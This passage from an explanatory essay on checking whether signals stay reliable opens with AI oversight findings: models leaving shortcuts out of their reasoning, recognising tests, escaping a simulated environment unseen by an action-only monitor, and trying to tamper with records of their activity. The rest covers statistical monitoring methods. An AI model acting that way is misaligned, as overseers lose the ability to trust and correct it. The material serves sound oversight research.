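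A similar pressure arose by accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. But the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

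*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, so its behaviour probably got worse while its reasoning appeared to improve. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, although a single small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

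### Evidence from older models

Even if nobody trains on a model's reasoning, evidence that the reasoning was informative may not hold for the next model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chance to monitor reasoning as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. Reading the reasoning is most useful when a model has to write its thoughts down to do a hard task and can't easily control what it writes.

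In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading reasoning models had little control over their written reasoning. By November, in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and their colleagues expected monitoring to become harder. They found that models that predict text better reason better without writing, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase control over written reasoning. The researchers describe both abilities, reasoning without writing and controlling written reasoning, as imperfect proxies for how well a monitor will work.

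Tests of newer models give similar results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected in May.

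The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports some of the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems of at most about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use, when nobody tells them to.

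AISI also tested whether models could leave a simulated restricted environment without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the least protected environment, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 45% of its attempts, compared with below 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs. Even so, anyone who used the monitor's failure rate on earlier models to predict its failure rate on this one would have underestimated the rate per attempt by a factor of three.

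Much of this change would happen even if nobody relied on the signal, because models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down. Developers can avoid the mistake in Google's training run by not penalizing the reasoning, but written reasoning will still become less necessary as models improve.

The model's age isn't a sufficient guide either. Cheng points out that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test didn't exist yet. The March finding was therefore a poor guide to at least one model already in use.

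### Models that recognise tests

Developers also rely on how a model behaves in tests before release, but this behavior is harder to interpret if the model can tell a test from real use. According to 凤凰网, in 96% of the runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

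Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate a when it suspects a test and at a rate b when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share q of test runs, the rate that researchers observe is

qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose they observe misbehaviour in 1% of a very large number of runs. The table gives the highest value of b consistent with that rate.

| Share of runs in which the model suspects a test | Highest possible rate when it doesn't |
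|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 96% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% |

The test result is the same in every row, but from each row to the next it becomes weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it does not treat the situation as a test. Sobel's game-theoretic model has the same structure, with an enemy who tells the truth while the stakes are low.

The last column gives worst cases, and b may well equal a. A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. The 96% figure shows that researchers can't assume the model was unaware of the test, but it doesn't show that suspecting a test made the model behave better.

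### What monitoring can still detect

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that the monitor in AISI's tests caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become much harder to monitor, and that its agents had sometimes tried to tamper with records of their own activity. But the reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any model had successfully manipulated its reasoning.

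Training can also improve the signal. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that made models easier to monitor in several settings, including when their reasoning had become less informative. According to the paper, monitoring can fail because the reasoning leaves out necessary information, because it expresses that information in a form that is hard to understand, or because the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from information that is clearly stated. The paper treats missing information as the most serious problem because a better monitor can't recover it.

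Training models to score higher on a measure of monitorability could raise the score partly by producing reasoning that suits the measure. But the researchers found that the reasoning also became more faithful, meaning it better matched how the models reached their answers. They have not yet established whether the improvement persists after further training or when a model tries to evade the monitor.

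## Checking reliability in the present

People can measure a signal's present reliability by comparing what it indicates with outcomes they observe under present conditions, without assuming that the present resembles the old record. If the signal's true reliability is r, the chance that it is right in all of n randomly chosen present cases is rⁿ. For r = 95%, this chance is 5.1% with 58 cases and 4.8% with 59. So if the signal is right in all of 59 cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its reliability is at least 95%.

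| Reliability to certify | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

With no errors, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the tolerated error rate, so certifying 99.9% takes about 3,000 cases.

A good signal can easily fail such a test. One that is right 98% of the time has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without an error. Priye and colleagues calculate how many cases give a good signal a reasonable chance of passing. If the target is 90% and the signal is really right 95% of the time, 179 cases give it an 80% chance of passing, with some errors allowed. If users want a guarantee that holds for 50 groups at once, they need 450 cases in each group. If the signal is really right only 91% of the time, they need 13,407 in each group, because 91% is so close to the target.

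### What the old record adds

These calculations ignore everything that people already know about the signal. Consider again the signal that nobody has checked for a year, which has a 78% chance of being intact (right 95% of the time) and is otherwise broken (right half the time). A right answer is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 times as likely from an intact signal as from a broken one, so after k successes in a row

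odds that it is intact = (0.78 / 0.22) × 1.9ᵏ.

| Successes in a row | Chance that the signal is intact | Bound with 95% confidence and no old record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 0% |
| 3 | 96% | 37% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 10 | 99.95% | 74% |
| 59 | practically 100% | 95% |

The same five successes support very different conclusions because the middle column uses the old record and the right-hand column doesn't. The 95% figure for an intact signal comes from the record. The other inputs are assumptions, including the claim that a broken signal is right only half the time. If a broken signal were right 85% of the time, five successes would raise the chance that the signal is intact only to 86%. The result would also be 86% if a broken signal were right half the time but the chance before the check were 20% instead of 78%.

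With the assumptions, we can also certify a signal that would probably fail the stricter test. An intact signal is right exactly 95% of the time, so it has less than a 5% chance of getting 59 cases right in a row.

### Outcomes that come late or not at all

Even a new check measures reliability in the recent past, because it takes time to collect enough cases and learn their outcomes. At ten outcomes a month, collecting 59 takes six months and collecting 299 takes two and a half years. If the link has a 2% chance of breaking each month, it has a 45% chance of breaking during those two and a half years. At the same monthly risk, a lender who waits a year to learn whether borrowers repaid can be at most 78% sure that the link still holds, even if the repayments prove that it held when the loans were made.

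In forecasting, the delay before an outcome is known is at least as long as the forecast horizon. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, warn that late outcomes may come from a regime that has ended, so strong corrections based on them can destabilise later forecasts. Their method leaves the forecasting model unchanged and adds a small correction, which it can reduce almost to nothing.

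Selective observation causes a different problem. Suppose a signal is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and users complain about half of the errors and 1% of the right answers. Someone who investigates only complaints will find 50 errors and nine right answers, and will estimate the signal's reliability at about 15%.

A reviewer can check some kinds of cases more than others, provided they choose cases before knowing the outcomes and correct for the uneven selection. Suppose a reviewer checks all 200 low-confidence predictions and a random tenth of the 800 high-confidence ones, and finds 140 of the 200 and 76 of the 80 right. The raw share of right answers is 77%. Counting each high-confidence case ten times gives the correct estimate, (140 + 760)/1,000 = 90%. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, shows that such weighting works even if the rule for choosing cases is bad, as long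 as every relevant case has some known chance of selection. The guarantee fails if the rule depends on the outcome, such as sending complaints for review.

Acting on a signal can hide whether it was right. Suppose the factory scraps every pump that sets off the alarm, without opening it. In the original conditions, the alarm was silent in 7,800 of 10,000 checks, and 200 of those pumps had a fault. The factory can still see that 97% of silences are right. But it can't tell how many of the 2,200 alarms were right, so for all it knows, the alarm's positive predictive value could be anything from 0% to 100%. A bank that refuses every applicant with a low credit score has the same problem. If good borrowers start to get low scores, the bank refuses them and never learns that they would have repaid, so the score seems as reliable as before.

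The factory can solve this by opening a random sample of the scrapped pumps. The check is more expensive for the bank, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. The bank could approve a random 2% of the applicants it would normally refuse and give each of them a weight of 50. Doctors often can't withhold treatment from a random sample of patients who test positive, because that could harm them, but they can sometimes confirm the diagnosis with a second test before treatment begins.

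### Repeated looks

People who monitor a signal usually check its results many times. Suppose a signal is as reliable as ever and its outcomes arrive in 20 equal batches. After each batch, someone tests all the outcomes so far, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance of at least one false alarm over the 20 tests is about 25%, and it keeps rising with further tests.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives an interval after every outcome, and there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. Users can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

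A fair bet can be used to test whether the signal is still right 95% of the time. A gambler stakes 1 on the claim that it is not. Each error by the signal multiplies the stake by 10, and each right answer multiplies it by about 0.526. If the signal is still right 95% of the time, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.526 ≈ 1. The chance that a fair bet ever reaches 20 times the original stake is at most 1 in 20, so an alarm that sounds at that point has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely.

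But the gambler loses almost everything while the signal works, and if the signal breaks late, the gambler needs a very long run of errors to recover. The CUSUM test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test will eventually give a false alarm, and the user can choose only how often. An alarm level of 10,000 keeps false alarms to at most one per 10,000 outcomes on average. The table gives the approximate number of outcomes before the alarm sounds, for tests designed to detect each drop.

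| Reliability falls from 95% to | Delay with alarm level 100 | Delay with alarm level 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 11 |
| 80% | 33 | 66 |
| 90% | 220 | 450 |
| 92.5% | 800 | 1,600 |

Halving the delay in detecting a drop in reliability means accepting up to a hundred times as many false alarms. The size of the drop affects this delay much more than the alarm level does, and small drops take a very long time to detect.

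Priye and colleagues measured this with their request classifiers. Their monitor labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 checkpoints, correcting for the repeated checks. When they turned confident correct predictions into errors at a severity of 2.5%, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that no such change has occurred. If the chance of a shift of this size was 50% beforehand, 2,000 probes without an alarm lower it only to 47%, even if the monitor never gives false alarms.

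Balachandran uses a confidence sequence to test whether an updated model is less accurate than the one it replaces. When both models make the same prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements can affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree in 0.5% of cases, the update can't be more than half a percentage point less accurate, and no outcomes are needed to show this. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the acceptable updates passed this way. But passing shows only that the new model is about as good as the old one. If a shift makes both models wrong in the same cases, the difference between them is still zero.

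On data without drift, the confidence sequence excluded the true difference in one of 4,290 runs, although the guarantee allowed 5%. It raised no false alarms in 2,406 runs where the update was no worse. When an update lowered accuracy by at least two points, it detected the drop within 5,000 cases 98.6% of the time, typically after 964 cases.

Under drift, the difference is not fixed, and the guarantee covers only a weighted average over the whole period. Balachandran tested how often the sequence excluded a simple running average, which the guarantee does not cover. It did so in 6.4% of runs with smooth drift and 15.9% of runs with sudden bursts.

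A version that restarted every 2,000 cases excluded its window's average in 0.01% of windows with smooth drift and 6.5% with bursts. Balachandran attributes the excess over 5% to bursts shorter than the window. The improvement under bursts is also less clear than it looks, because each run contained 20 windows and so had an average of 1.3 failures.

### Alarms that use only inputs

Because outcomes take time to arrive, many monitoring systems track the inputs and raise an alarm when their distribution changes. Old outcomes and new inputs generally aren't enough to determine present accuracy, so these systems can raise an alarm when accuracy hasn't dropped and fail to raise one when it has.

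*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model that sorts cases into several classes has a perfect past record. Then the correct answers become random for a recognisable group of cases. If this group makes up 10% of cases and there are five classes, accuracy falls to 92%. The distribution of inputs stays the same, so an alarm based on inputs can't detect the change.

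Now suppose the answers for this group were always random, and the group becomes rarer. The inputs have changed, so a sensitive alarm will sound, even though the model is now right more often. With enough data, such an alarm can also detect tiny changes in the inputs that don't affect accuracy.

The bound on present error that Huang and colleagues use therefore includes a separate term for changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. Nobody can estimate that term without new outcomes.

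### Checking the link directly

Sometimes people can check whether the link between signal and outcome still holds without waiting for outcomes, as the engineer did by confirming that outside air reached the barometer. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, tested this with AI agents that keep notes about earlier tasks. An agent might note which payment account belongs to a friend's phone number. If the number passes to somebody else and the agent trusts its note, the agent will send money to a stranger.

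The agents attempted 700 tasks six times each. In one version the relevant data changed without notice before the fourth attempt, and in the other they stayed the same. The table shows success on the last three attempts.

| Agent | Data unchanged | Data changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72% | 69% |
| Memory without checks | 83% | 18% |
| Memory with live checks | 81% | 71% |

The live checks looked up the facts that had justified the stored answer, such as who owned the phone number. In tasks that required an action, agents that trusted their notes acted on the wrong target 143 times out of 849 after the change, compared with once when live checks were used.

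Ren and Zhang also tried making notes expire. In a longer experiment with changes at irregular times, agents whose notes expired after two, three or four attempts succeeded in 66% to 70% of tasks after a change. Agents that checked their notes and used any differences to repair them succeeded in 89%, and used fewer resources overall. Short expiry periods made agents redo work that was still valid, and the agents still missed changes that happened before their notes expired.

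The designer of a check has to decide how much data it should examine. In a separate simulation, checks of the complete state of the data wrongly suspended valid notes in up to 41.3% of cases, because they reacted to irrelevant changes. Narrow checks raised no false alarms in 3,271 tests where only irrelevant data had changed. But some narrow checks, which looked only at the top few items in a ranking, missed all 18 changes in which the researchers moved a lower item to the top. A check of every item found all 18 but needed about three times as many look-ups.

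### Averages that hide failures

A signal can pass a fresh check of its average reliability and still fail for a whole group. Zhou and colleagues describe a population in which a model has memorised 90% of the cases. Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible outcomes for each case. These prediction sets could reach 90% coverage by including the true outcome for every memorised case and for none of the others.

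Their audited conformal prediction uses a modest number of fresh outcomes to reduce this problem:

1. Split the fresh cases into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train an audit model, which predicts where the old model will be wrong.
3. Combine the two models' outputs, so that cases the audit model considers doubtful get longer lists.
4. Use the second part to set the threshold that gives 90% coverage on average.

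They tested the method on the cancer-detection tissue images, 90% from the original hospital and 10% from another. Ordinary conformal prediction, recalibrated on fresh cases, reached 90% coverage overall but fell well short on images where the old model was unreliable. The audited versions covered more of those images with lists about as short. The 90% guarantee holds even if the audit model is poor, but the improvement on difficult cases depends on how good that model is. All of this assumes that future cases come from the same population as the fresh ones.

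An average over time can also hide failures. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting its prediction sets as outcomes arrive. Let α be the target miss rate, such as 10%, and αₜ the miss rate that the method uses to set its threshold at step t. Let errₜ be 1 if the list missed the true outcome and 0 if it contained it. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

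where γ is a small step size. After a miss, αₜ falls and the next list tends to be longer. After a success, it rises slightly and the next list tends to be shorter.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If αₜ falls below zero, the list contains every outcome and can't miss, so αₜ must rise again. If it rises above 1, the list is empty and must miss, so αₜ must fall. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far the total number of misses can depart from its target. Over T steps,

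|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses. With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the miss rate is at most 1.8 percentage points from the target after 10,000 steps, and at most 18 points from it after 1,000.

The method can satisfy this guarantee without being useful at any particular moment. Suppose a break makes the old scores so misleading that every list misses unless it contains all outcomes. With the same settings, the method could miss 23 times in a row before αₜ falls below zero. From then on, it would list every outcome about nine times out of ten and miss the rest of the time. Its long-run coverage would be the guaranteed 90%, but none of its lists would be informative. A larger γ shortens the run of misses but makes the lists fluctuate more in stable periods.

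### When a check is representative

A check shows reliability only for the kind of cases it samples. Those cases should match the ones in which people will use the signal, with the same mix of groups, season and stakes. The source of the signal should also behave the same way during a check as at other times.

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The full pollution controls worked only during the tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would only have measured the laboratory emissions more precisely. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

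AI models that recognise tests may behave differently during them, so the results may not show how reliable the models are in ordinary use. One remedy is to check a random sample of what a source has already done in ordinary use, as tax authorities do when they audit filed returns. The source then has no test to recognise, although it may still behave differently when the stakes are unusually high.

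### What to do when in doubt

Suppose the signal from the earlier example is still unchecked after a year, so its next indication has an 85% chance of being right. Acting on it gains 1 if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. Acting would break even if the signal were right 91% of the time, so acting now loses 0.64 on average.

When it is unclear whether a signal is still reliable, the safest response is to abstain or to pass the decision to somebody with better information. If outcomes appear whether or not anybody acts, the user can keep recording what the signal indicates and return to it once it proves reliable. But if outcomes appear only after an action, a user who always abstains never learns whether the signal works.

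Using a signal at lower stakes still produces outcomes to check it against. Five uses at a tenth of the full stakes lose about 0.3 in total on average. There is a 61% chance that the signal will be right all five times, and if it is, each later use at full stakes gains about 0.4 on average. This doesn't work with a source that tells the truth only while the stakes are low.

Another response is to consult a second signal. Suppose two signals each have an 85% chance of being right about which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. When they agree, they have a 97% chance of being right if their links to the outcome break independently, but only a 93% chance if the same event would break both links, even if their individual errors are otherwise independent. Two barometers in the same pressurised cabin are little better than one. A barometer and a satellite image are much less likely to fail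 together, and a sudden rise in disagreement between them is a sign, detectable without knowing the outcomes, that a link may have broken.

Users can also check more often. Suppose a check costs K, using a broken signal costs L a month, and the monthly chance of a break is h. If every check detects a break, checking every m months costs about K/m + hLm/2 a month while hm is small. The cheapest interval is

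m = √(2K / hL).

With K = 100, L = 400 and h = 2%, this is five months. If breaks become four times as likely, it falls to two and a half months.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that chooses between such responses. The system watches for changes in the inputs and uses a random sample of recent outcomes to calculate an upper bound on the recent error rate. If the bound exceeds 20%, it stops making unverified predictions and prepares to return to an earlier model or retrain. The table shows the results for tissue images that arrived from one hospital after another, with outcomes arriving 50 steps late.

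| Response | Safety violations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 46 | 3.2 |
| Abstain when the model is uncertain | 14 | 9.8 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 41.5 |
| Adapt the model continuously | 3 | 58.0 |
| Choose responses without the error bound | 7 | 18.7 |
| Choose responses with the error bound | 0 | 24.6 |

The researchers set their own units for resource use, counting 0.05 for each outcome and 12 for retraining, so another user might rank the responses differently. Alarms used few resources but left the model in use while it was failing.

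The bound covers the average error over a recent window, so it can also react late. If a model's error rate jumps from 5% to 50%, the window's average reaches 20% only once a third of the window comes after the jump. Until then, a system with a 20% limit would keep using the model, even if every outcome were available immediately and the average were computed exactly.
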